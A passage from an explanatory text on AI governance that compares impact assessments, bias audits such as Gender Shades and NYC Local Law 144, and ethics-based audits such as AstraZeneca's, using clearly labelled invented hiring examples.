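7. Collect and analyse data on the system's consequences, keep a record, and draw up an action plan.
8. Publish an appropriate amount of detail, keep monitoring, and start again if the technology, the law or the consequences change.

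The second step is the weakest. Stahl and colleagues expect that most systems will have a social impact, but they allow an organisation to stop if its project merely improves an existing process. An employer could easily describe the CV tool that way, since it already sorted applicants and the tool would do it faster. The employer doesn't consult applicants until the third step. It would be safer to let some of them comment before the employer decides there is nothing to assess.

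The review covers instructions for assessments, so it doesn't show what happens when people follow them. Stahl and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether these assessments bring the promised benefits. They found an early trial by the Ada Lovelace Institute, for a proposed platform that would give researchers access to medical images from Britain's National Health Service. The trial consisted of a literature review, 20 expert interviews and the design of a process, so it could not show whether patients would be better off. The review's search ended before the EU adopted its fundamental rights impact assessment and the international standard ISO/IEC 42005 appeared.

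### Checking rights before other values

UNESCO cites the legal scholar Mantelero for work on adapting human rights impact assessment to AI. In Mantelero's model, HRESIA (human rights, ethical and social impact assessment), assessors start with human rights, because these are binding and courts have already worked out much of what they require. A system that violates them fails, however popular it is. Assessors move on to ethical and social questions only if the system passes.

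One of those questions is whether the community finds the system acceptable. People may reject predictive policing, for example, even where the law permits it and provides safeguards. Another is whether something else could solve the same problem. Before a city buys AI cameras to prevent crime, the assessors should ask whether the money would do more good spent on social support.

The assessors would first ask whether the video stage discriminates against disabled applicants. If it did, they would not weigh that against the hours it saves recruiters. This is a good way to avoid the problem with risk scores, where a gain for one group can cancel out a violation of another person's rights. If the employer fixed the discrimination, the assessors would then ask how applicants feel about performing for a machine, and whether recruiters could learn as much from a ten-minute phone call.

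Mantelero doubts that a questionnaire can handle the second stage alone. Assessors can check answers about privacy against existing law, but they cannot check answers about a community's values until someone finds out what those values are. The model therefore relies on a committee of independent experts who talk to the people affected. However, two committees could reach different verdicts on the same tool. That may be right if the two communities want different things, but an outsider will struggle to tell whether the difference comes from the communities or the experts.

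### Measuring what changed

Assessors can do everything described so far before launch. To find out what effects a system had, they need a baseline, a comparison and a measured change.

The right baseline for an impact assessment is sometimes what would happen without the project, rather than the situation before it. *Assembling Accountability*, a Data & Society report by Moss, Metcalf and colleagues on what AI can learn from other impact assessments, describes a 2014 case in which an oil company wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. Its consultants recorded the state of the air, soil, water and wildlife, then compared the plan with a smaller version and with no drilling at all. Even without drilling, erosion and other human activity would have changed the land.

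After a system launches, assessors can improve on a forecast by comparing people the system has affected with people it has not yet reached. Stahl and colleagues give the example of a parole board that began using machine-learning forecasts to help decide which prisoners to release. In a 2017 study, Berk examined whether the forecasts changed the proportion or kinds of prisoners released, or the number of arrests after release. The board had introduced the forecasts gradually, so Berk could compare cases decided with and without them. Chance had plausibly determined which cases fell into which group. Otherwise, a difference in arrests might only have meant that the two groups contained different kinds of prisoners.

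The same approach works for the video stage. In an invented example, 400 of 10,000 applicants declared a disability in the year before the employer introduced this stage, and 300 of 10,000 did in the year after. The share also fell slightly at a similar employer nearby that did not add a video stage.

| | Declared a disability, year before | Declared a disability, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
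| Employer that added the video stage | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| Similar employer that did not | 500 | 475 | −5% |

If the first employer had followed the same trend as the second, it would have had 5% fewer such applicants anyway:

expected number without the video stage = 400 × (475 ÷ 500) = 380

estimated effect = 300 − 380 = −80

The first employer seems to have lost about 80 disabled applicants because of the video stage, and would probably have lost the other 20 anyway. Numbers this small vary by chance from year to year, so the true loss from the video stage could be anywhere from about 10 to about 150. The second employer's result might also have had an unusual cause. The first employer could get a firmer answer by adding the video stage to a randomly chosen half of its vacancies and comparing them with the rest.

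A test of the system's outputs would miss all this. Suppose 10% of applicants get an interview. Before the change, 40 of the 400 people who declared a disability got one, as did 960 of the other 9,600. Afterwards, the figures were 30 of 300 and 970 of 9,700. A bias audit that compared interview rates would find nothing wrong, because the rate is 10% for both groups in both years, yet ten fewer disabled people got an interview. People put off by the video stage never applied, so they are not in the data the auditor tests.

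The count alone doesn't show why the number fell. The 80 disabled people may have seen the word "video" in the advertisement and looked elsewhere, or they may have applied as before but stopped declaring a disability, for fear that it would count against them on camera. To find out, assessors could check how many people ticked "prefer not to say" and how many gave up halfway through the form, and run an anonymous survey. They should also look for benefits, because the video stage may have helped people with thin CVs who come across well in person.

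The estimate also depends on someone having recorded the 400. An employer that starts asking about disability only after launch has no baseline and cannot collect one later. Planning for the measurement therefore has to begin before launch.

### How impacts drift away from harms

The figure of 80 lost applicants is useful, but somebody had to decide to count them. Data & Society argues that every impact is constructed in this way. Assessors choose what to measure and how, and their choices depend on who commissioned the assessment and who might have to answer for the result. An employer could therefore report a smaller impact by narrowing the gap between its tool's error rates for men and women, while people still unfairly missed out on jobs.

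The choice of client could determine whether an assessment finds the problem with the video stage, even if the work is honest and competent. An employer that commissions an assessment of "effects on applicants" has excluded the 80 people who never applied, probably without meaning to, so its assessment would miss the problem. A disability charity would have started with those 80 people and found it.

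Data & Society gives an example from Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya people had fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, under international pressure over its role in the violence, Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights there. The consultants visited Myanmar and interviewed about 60 people who were affected or had a stake in the matter. Their report covered impacts on security, privacy, free expression and several other rights, but did not contain the word "refugee" or any synonym for it.

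"Rights holders" is the standard term in human rights work, and the consultants did warn that people could use Facebook accounts to incite violence. Describing harms as violations of recognised rights also lets others hold a company to an international standard. But a reader of the report could learn that the right to security was at risk without learning that hundreds of thousands of people had lost their homes.

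Systems can also do harm while working as intended. Face recognition errors lead to wrongful arrests, but an accurate system can still frighten people away from a protest. Data & Society calls this the specification dilemma. The video stage poses the same problem, since it could score every recording correctly and still deter people.

Data & Society's researchers accept that all measurement simplifies and that an institution cannot act on every individual's experience. They think a shared measure is necessary even though it will leave out some harms, but they are concerned about whether anyone can challenge the choice of measure. People have challenged such choices in environmental assessment for decades. Through lawsuits, new laws and research, the list of impacts has grown to include traffic, archaeological sites and whether poor neighbourhoods get more than their share of pollution. The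 gap between measured impacts and actual harms can therefore shrink, but in environmental assessment this took pressure from outsiders with some power.

### Can participation close the gap?

As a remedy, Data & Society proposes that assessors keep the impacts they assess as close as possible to the harms people experience, and that a wide range of people help design the assessment process. It also proposes that the designers guard against the known ways each component of an assessment can fail, from its legal basis to its provisions for redress. Participation is the obvious way to achieve the first two proposals, and nearly every instrument recommends it.

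A few conversations with disabled jobseekers would probably have revealed the problem with the video stage before launch, and more cheaply than collecting a year of data. But the right people are hard to find. The employer has contact details only for those who applied, and in the year after launch they were all willing to be filmed. If it surveys them, it may well conclude that disabled applicants don't mind being filmed. To reach disabled jobseekers who didn't apply, it would have to go through disability organisations or job centres.

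Data & Society describes other ways consultation fails. It can exploit people by expecting them to give their time and knowledge without pay. It can be perfunctory, because it is required but nobody has to act on the result. It can also exclude people who cannot afford to take part or do not know that a system affects them. Mantelero adds that volunteers tend to be wealthier and better educated than the general public. Paying participants and selecting them more carefully would help with some of these problems, and an ordinary employer could do both.

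The second part of the remedy requires more than most consultations offer. UNESCO tells teams to consult a range of people when filling in the tables of effects, but UNESCO has already chosen the tables' headings, and the team decides whom to invite. People who helped to design the process could ask for different measurements. For example, disabled jobseekers might ask the employer to publish how many people abandon the application at the video stage, which an employer is unlikely to suggest.

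Participation helps least with the third part, because some of the failures concern who has power. Data & Society uses a definition of accountability in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. If the employer commissions the assessment, receives it and decides how to respond, it fills both roles. Stakeholders can tell the employer that the video stage is driving people away, but they cannot make the employer offer a phone call instead.

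Environmental law provides the power that ethical impact assessment lacks. A company that wants to drill on federal land needs a permit from an agency that can refuse it, the public can comment, and opponents can sue if they think the assessment was inadequate. Opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline sued with some success. But Data & Society points out that this system protects some people much better than others, because American courts have often failed minority communities that objected to polluting projects near their homes.

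## Algorithmic audits that test a system's outputs

Disabled jobseekers cannot make an employer drop the video stage of its hiring process, but an outsider may be able to test the software and publish the result. A bias audit needs less cooperation than an impact assessment, because the auditor only needs to see the system's inputs and outputs. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, independent researchers and investigative journalists carried out most published bias audits. Companies can also run these tests on their own systems, and New York City has required a bias audit for some hiring software since July 2023.

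### From hypothesis to finding

An auditor starts with a claim that the test could prove wrong, such as "the CV tool selects women less often than men". A ranked list of harms can suggest which claim to test. The auditor then defines the groups to compare and picks a metric, such as a selection rate or an error rate. The groups usually come from discrimination law, so an audit can miss groups that no legal category covers, such as applicants marked down for using a particular free CV template.

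Next, the auditor needs inputs, and there are four common ways to get them:

- **Scraping.** A program sends a website thousands of requests and records the answers. This may breach the site's terms of service, though the Ada Lovelace Institute cites US district court rulings that breaching them to look for discrimination does not violate the federal computer fraud law.
- **Invented people.** The auditor submits matched CVs or sets up sock-puppet accounts.
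- **Volunteers.** Real users share what a system shows them. In the project Who Targets Me, volunteers install a browser extension that records the political advertising they see.
- **Company records.** The auditor gets the system's past decisions from the company that uses it.

Matched CVs are best for isolating a cause, because only the changed detail can explain a difference in scores, but they may not resemble real applications. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, considers data donated by real people more faithful to their experience than simulated data, though volunteers may not be typical. Company records cover everyone who applied, but the auditor has to trust the company that supplies them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, suggest that regulators check a small random share of audits by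 running the system themselves. They have direct experience of this problem because they work for Eticas.ai, a firm that sells bias audits.

Finally, the auditor calculates the metric for each group, compares the results, and estimates how much of the difference could be due to chance. Diakopoulos adds that in a strong audit, the auditor states the scope, the thresholds and the limits of the data. Otherwise the company can criticize the method instead of responding to the finding.

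### Gender Shades

In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of three commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified people in photographs as men or women. The researchers collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which gave them many dark-skinned and light-skinned people of both sexes. They labelled each photograph by gender and skin type, ran the set through each service, and counted the errors.

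All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A single accuracy figure for everybody, or separate figures for men and women, would have hidden most of this gap.

About a year later, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini thought that naming the companies had increased public pressure, and that testing several at once had given each a reason to keep up with its competitors.

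The second audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not covered. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, both much closer to the old results than to the best new ones. This is decent evidence that the first audit made a difference, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos a year earlier, so they may have been improving too. The three companies named in the first audit also knew what kind of test to prepare for. Some people would also object to a service that sorts everyone into two genders by appearance, however accurate it was.

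### How the choice of metric decides the verdict

Suppose an auditor gets a year of records for the CV tool, with a new set of invented figures. The tool selected 1,800 of 6,000 men (30%) and 840 of 4,000 women (21%). The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists it among the numerical tests that guide established auditing. The CV tool falls below this threshold. To reach 0.80, it would have had to select 960 women, 120 more than it did.

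Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in selection rates, because with this many applicants a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.65 to 0.75. With only 100 applications from men and 100 from women, the same selection rates would give an interval from about 0.43 to 1.14, and the auditor could not tell whether the tool favoured either group.

Now suppose that 2,000 of the men and 1,000 of the women were qualified for the job, and that the tool selected 75% of each.

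| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 1.00 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 300 of 4,000 (7.5%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 0.40 |
| All applicants selected | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 840 of 4,000 (21%) | 0.70 |

An auditor who looks only at qualified applicants will report that the tool treats men and women equally, but one who looks at unqualified applicants will report that men are two and a half times as likely as women to get an interview. Both findings are arithmetically correct, as is the figure of 0.70 that another auditor reports.

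A third of the men but only a quarter of the women were qualified, which accounts for much of the low overall ratio. Even a tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would have a ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold.

The right metric depends on the auditor's concern. If the concern is that the company hires few women, the overall ratio is a sensible place to start, because the cause may be an advertisement that puts women off or a requirement the job doesn't need. If the concern is that the software misreads women's CVs, the auditor needs to compare people with similar qualifications. An auditor who has all three figures should report them all.

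Usually, though, nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants were qualified, because nobody interviewed them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand why lawmakers like the impact ratio, which doesn't need this information, but they call it "limited and misleading" as a sole test of fairness. Data on who is qualified can also be wrong. If the employer defines "qualified" as "rated highly by our recruiters in the past", the definition will include any prejudice those recruiters had, and the result won't show it. A US health care algorithm had a similar problem because it predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their needs.

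Discrimination law deals with this by adding a second question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (Burrows, 2026). *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* explains that the disparate impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protect workers from hiring practices that create unfair barriers for some groups. On this view, a ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate, and the employer may be able to justify it. Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, also warns that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. If it succeeds, a low ratio will have less legal force.

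### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using certain software to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish such audits for commercial products.

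The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the last condition to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

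An employer would need an audit if its recruiters simply invited the applicants at the top of the CV tool's list. The law would not apply if the employer gave the tool's score and a recruiter's own mark equal weight. Software that searches for people who haven't yet applied is also exempt. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, a discretion that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered".

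#### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The department's worked example shows why the combination is useful. The tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, a ratio of 0.98, and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. In a group this small, one selection can change the ratio considerably. The tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women, and selecting an eighth would raise their ratio to 0.90.

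If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score for all applicants and works out what share of each group scored above it. This can hide a larger gap among the top scorers. The CV tool scores all 10,000 applicants, so 5,000 will be above the median, assuming no ties. Suppose they are 3,120 men (52% of the men) and 1,880 women (47% of the women). The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.90. Recruiters interview only the top 2,640, where the ratio is 0.70, but the employer could comply with the law by publishing the 0.90 figure.

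*Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023) argues that the share of a group scoring above the median cannot reliably detect bias, because it does not show how the group's scores are spread on either side of the median. The paper finds the same problem in data from a real recruitment tool. An earlier draft of the city's rule compared average scores, which has a similar defect. Comparing the groups at the score where recruiters stop reading would be better.

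#### Small groups and borrowed data

Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish this exception. They point out that Native Americans and Pacific Islanders are below 2% of the city's population, as are men and women of two or more races when counted separately. The published summary must still give the excluded group's size and its selection or scoring rate, which limits the damage because any reader can calculate the missing ratio.

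A minimum number of people would make more sense as a cut-off than a percentage. In another of the department's examples, an employer has 168 applicants with known sex and race, including four Pacific Islander women. The auditor has to include these women because they are 2.4% of the total. Two of the four score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If one more did, the ratio would be 1.00. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is more than enough for a useful estimate.

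Auditors must normally use records of the tool's real decisions, but several employers can pool their records. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers about the law, confirms that the employers can have hired for different types of job, so a bank's published audit could be based mostly on decisions about shop assistants.

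If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, but the department sets no requirements for that data. It also doesn't specify a test of statistical significance. It forbids auditors to use software to guess applicants' race or sex, which prevents errors from wrong guesses but leaves out everyone who declined to answer. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect from the population figures in some published audits that the data did not come from New York.

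#### What the employer publishes, and why nobody can fail

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose race or sex was unknown, and each group's size, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using it on applicants who live in the city, the employer must tell them about the tool and the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

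The law sets no pass mark, and the department confirms that employers do not have to do anything in particular about an audit's findings. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a complaint.

The penalties are for failing to test or disclose. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Thirty days of use without an audit would cost at most $44,000, which a large company could easily afford, although each failure to notify an applicant is a further violation.

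A reasonable argument against a pass mark is that a perfect CV tool could have a ratio of 0.75, and a legal minimum of 0.80 would encourage its owner to adjust the scores until the ratio looked acceptable. Even without a pass mark, the city could have required employers to explain a low ratio publicly, or to show that the tool measures something the job needs. Before the rule was final, one commenter in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that nobody can judge bias without considering whether the scores are valid.

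### Did employers comply?

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports that employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in the first six months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that their software fell outside the definition, and some may have ignored the law. An outsider cannot tell which, and the title *Null Compliance* refers to this uncertainty. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. Hiring software may be mostly fair by this measure, but an employer with an embarrassing result also has a strong incentive to decide that the law does not cover its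 tool. We can therefore infer little from the published audits about hiring software in general.

The law has also done little for applicants. *New Research*, which describes a study by Consumer Reports, Cornell University and Data & Society, concluded that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits and notices. A City of New York (2025) document lists the lack of a central public place for audit reports among the law's limitations. The audits have been more useful to researchers. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the published audits and analysed them together, which would have been impossible if employers had kept the results private.

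In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the verdict as "ineffective". The department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These included doubts about the auditors' independence and the data, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on the law, and Timko and Schmidt's consultancy sells bias audits, so both benefit if employers are nervous.)

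All 32 companies had published something, so the review could not count violations among employers that had published nothing. The worst cases may well be among those employers.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Better call handling would help only a little, because applicants who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that software was involved.

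The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a department with a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Pricing and subscriptions are also priorities, so it is too early to say how much of the extra effort will go into enforcing Local Law 144.

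Lawmakers have also begun to adopt measures other than the annual ratio. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which is closer to an impact assessment. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Beyond the test

A careful bias audit can show that a system's outputs differed between the groups tested over a certain period by more than chance would explain. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation, so the finding is much harder to dismiss than a severity score that assessors agreed on.

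An audit's finding covers only the groups the auditor compared. New York requires figures for sex and race but not for age or disability. An auditor can add them, but an employer paying for the minimum has little reason to request them. Audits also focus on a few kinds of decision. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* notes that prominent audits examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, and it samples everyday activities to look for disparities elsewhere. Some harms, such as a chatbot repeating a stereotype in casual conversation, do not involve selecting anyone.

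An audit of the software can also miss what people do before and after it runs. Suppose the CV tool selects 30% of men and 27% of women, a healthy ratio of 0.90, and managers then hire 20% of the men they interview and 15% of the women. Overall, 6% of male applicants and about 4% of female applicants get a job, so the ratio for the whole process is about 0.68. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino have seen human decisions significantly change the final result after the software has produced its output, and they want documentation at every stage.

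An employer can rely on a New York audit for a year, but the vendor might retrain the tool a month after the audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that researchers run most bias audits only once or twice, and called for methods that work continuously. An employer could easily repeat the calculation every month from its own records. One month's figures would be noisy. With 500 men and 333 women, and the original selection rates of 30% and 21%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would have a range of roughly 0.55 to 0.90. A steady decline over several months would still be visible.

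A good impact ratio is also not evidence that a tool is worth using. If the employer picked interviewees by lottery, men and women would have almost the same selection rate and the impact ratio would be close to 1.00, but the lottery would reject most of the best candidates. In the department's example with 168 applicants, the software scores people for "culture fit". The auditor has to report the scoring rates and impact ratios for every group, but does not have to check whether culture fit is related to job performance.

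## Audits against ethical principles and written standards

An ethics-based audit checks a system against a principle such as "we choose people on merit", so the auditor has to ask whether a criterion like "culture fit" has anything to do with the job. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) gives three reasons to expect such audits to help: regular and open procedures improve governance, looking for problems during design can prevent harm, and an independent auditor is more likely to be objective. But he warns that as long as the field has no established best practice, claims that a system has been audited may give people a false sense of security.

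### From a principle to a finding

Auditors cannot check a principle directly, so they first turn it into a requirement, which is something the organisation must do. They then pick an indicator, which is something observable that shows whether the organisation meets the requirement. They gather evidence on the indicator and compare it with the requirement to reach a finding.

Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency from explainability. They call a system transparent if information about its design, data and use is available, and explainable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions. The European Commission's expert group on AI used "transparency" to cover both. It wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI system and to get explanations suited to them.

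Suppose the employer with the CV tool has published the principle "We are transparent with applicants about our use of AI". The auditor and the employer agree on two requirements, and the auditor then examines a sample of 50 job advertisements and the year's 40 requests for an explanation. The figures are invented.

| Step | Telling applicants about the tool | Explaining rejections |
|---|---|---|
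| Requirement | Every advertisement says that software ranks CVs | Every rejected applicant who asks gets an explanation within 14 days |
| Indicator | Share of advertisements with the notice | Share of requests with a reply in time |
| Evidence | 46 of 50 advertisements have the notice | The log shows 34 replies in time to 40 requests |
| Result | 92% | 85% |
| Finding | Not met, because one department left out the notice four times | Not met, because six replies were late |

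The 85% rate includes all 34 letters, but in 25 of them the employer says only that other applicants were a closer match. The other nine name something that the tool counted against the applicant, such as a missing qualification. If the auditor reads "explanation" more strictly, to require a reason that the applicant could check or act on, the same evidence shows that the employer met the requirement in nine cases out of 40, or 22.5%.

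The auditor also had to use judgement earlier, in choosing the requirements and indicators. The two requirements cover what the employer tells applicants but leave out whether recruiters understand the ranking and whether anyone outside the vendor knows how it trained the tool. The indicator for the first requirement shows that the employer published a sentence, but a survey might find that only a third of applicants noticed it. The auditor must also judge how much a failure matters. Four missing notices from one careless department are less worrying than four that a manager removed on purpose. Some yardsticks leave nearly all of this to the auditor. One criterion in *Impact Matters!* is whether a project "sufficiently" creates "meaningful transparency", and the auditor has to interpret both terms.

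A written standard moves much of the judgement from the auditor to the people who wrote it. If a standard required an employer's letters to job applicants to name the three factors that most lowered the applicant's score, two auditors reading the same letters would probably agree on whether they complied. This consistency is why organisations can seek certification against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. But the employer could pass the audit by naming the three factors in jargon that no applicant understands.

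Detailed audit criteria also depend on their authors' experience. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for auditors to test, draws on audits of more than 50 systems in 12 sectors. It acknowledges that its most developed categories are those that auditors had to make testable over repeated audits. Such a list will give an auditor much more to check in familiar sectors than in new ones, even if the new ones are more dangerous.

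### An internal audit in five stages

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. The group argued that outside auditors usually see only a system's outputs, and usually after it has begun to affect people, while employees can examine the training data and design and can recommend abandoning a product. Until the industry has formal standards, the group proposed auditing products against the company's own AI principles.

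Much of the audit method comes from older industries. Safety engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways a design could fail and decide which to prevent first. Medical device makers must keep a design history file, a record that lets somebody else reconstruct how they developed a product and dealt with its risks.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consultancy that has five AI principles and two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

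The first stage is scoping, which amounts to a small ethical impact assessment. The auditors confirm which principles apply, study what the product is for, and look for similar systems that have caused trouble. They then write an ethical review of who is likely to be affected and how, which should involve independent experts and people from marginalised groups. To inform the review, they write a social impact assessment of how the system might change people's health, rights, communities and way of life.

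In the mapping stage, the auditors record who built what, interview the engineers and start the failure analysis. The interviews are important because a decision that made sense to one team, such as the choice of a dataset, can cause problems when combined with another team's decision. Even the photo booth carries risks, since it may not work for some autistic people or for people whose culture treats a photograph as a formal occasion. With the other product, a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

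In the third stage, the auditors collect documents, which the researchers call artifacts. Two especially useful ones are the model card, which states what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected and what it contains. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that more than three-quarters of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger. If a document doesn't exist, the auditors can write it themselves or require the product team to do so.

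In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, guided by the failure analysis. They then rate each threat to a principle as high, mid or low, according to its likelihood and severity. This rating is an ethical risk assessment that uses labels instead of the numbers Hasan and colleagues would use.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles, agree on remedies with the engineers, and record everything in a design history file and a summary report. The photo booth could go ahead once the engineers had retrained it on more varied faces and made the smile trigger optional. The company might delay or cancel the child abuse screening tool.

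Raji and colleagues don't propose thresholds for ethical risks, such as how small a performance gap between groups has to be before a product can launch. Safety engineers have thresholds below which they tolerate a risk, and the researchers hope that ethicists will develop similar ones. Without them, the auditors have to negotiate with the product team, and the auditors are employees of the company that wants to sell the product. The researchers recognise this conflict of interest and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They see internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks.

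Both clients are imaginary, so the paper also cannot show how well the procedure works under commercial pressure, such as when a company would have to cancel a product it has already spent money on.

### AstraZeneca's audit

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is a case study of an audit at AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees. The company uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles: the company's AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. AstraZeneca had itself audited against these principles in the last quarter of 2021. Over 12 months, the researchers sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

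AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work and hired a large professional services firm to do it. A confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from naming the firm. They call the firm an independent third party, but by a stricter definition it was a second party, because AstraZeneca was the client and its decision-makers were the audience.

The firm examined how AstraZeneca governed AI across the company and looked more closely at selected projects. Its auditors interviewed managers and developers and read samples of their documents. They did not inspect source code, datasets or model outputs, which surprised some employees. One said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

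#### What the researchers found

AstraZeneca employees disagreed about what the principles applied to. The internal audit department wanted a broad definition of AI so that no risk would be missed. Some managers and statisticians objected that they had used the same statistical techniques for years and didn't need more rules. The company settled the matter with examples. A routine statistical test in data analysis is outside the rules, but an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial is covered.

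This was a sensible compromise, but it left the company without a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on AstraZeneca's business units to choose which projects to examine closely. This may be the audit's most serious weakness, because even managers acting in good faith are likely to suggest a project with tidy records and a cooperative team.

The auditors also had trouble with systems from outside suppliers. AstraZeneca had committed, under "fair", to endeavour to use "robust, inclusive datasets". When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee replied, "I don't know to be honest." The external partner had not shared the data. An employer that bought its CV tool from a vendor would be in the same position. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions and contracts. Otherwise, strict rules for a company's own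 systems could encourage it to outsource its riskiest projects.

Parts of the company also understood risk differently. Researchers who worked with patients thought of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi suggest checking compliance with rules by the same procedure everywhere, but adapting open-ended questions about risk to each part of the business.

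AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing its principles and another year introducing them, yet some employees still had not heard of the document that explained how to comply. The approaching audit gave managers a reason to discuss the principles with their teams and to set up controls they could show to the auditors. The auditors learned most from open questions and follow-ups, because a checklist would have shown whether a team had considered fairness but not how it had decided what "fair" meant.

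#### What the study leaves open

Mökander and Floridi studied how hard it is to carry out an audit. They did not measure whether AstraZeneca's systems treated anyone better afterwards, and they do not report the firm's verdict on each principle, so the study does not show whether AstraZeneca's AI was fair. They describe audits without technical tests as "fundamentally unable" to verify the effects of self-learning systems over time.

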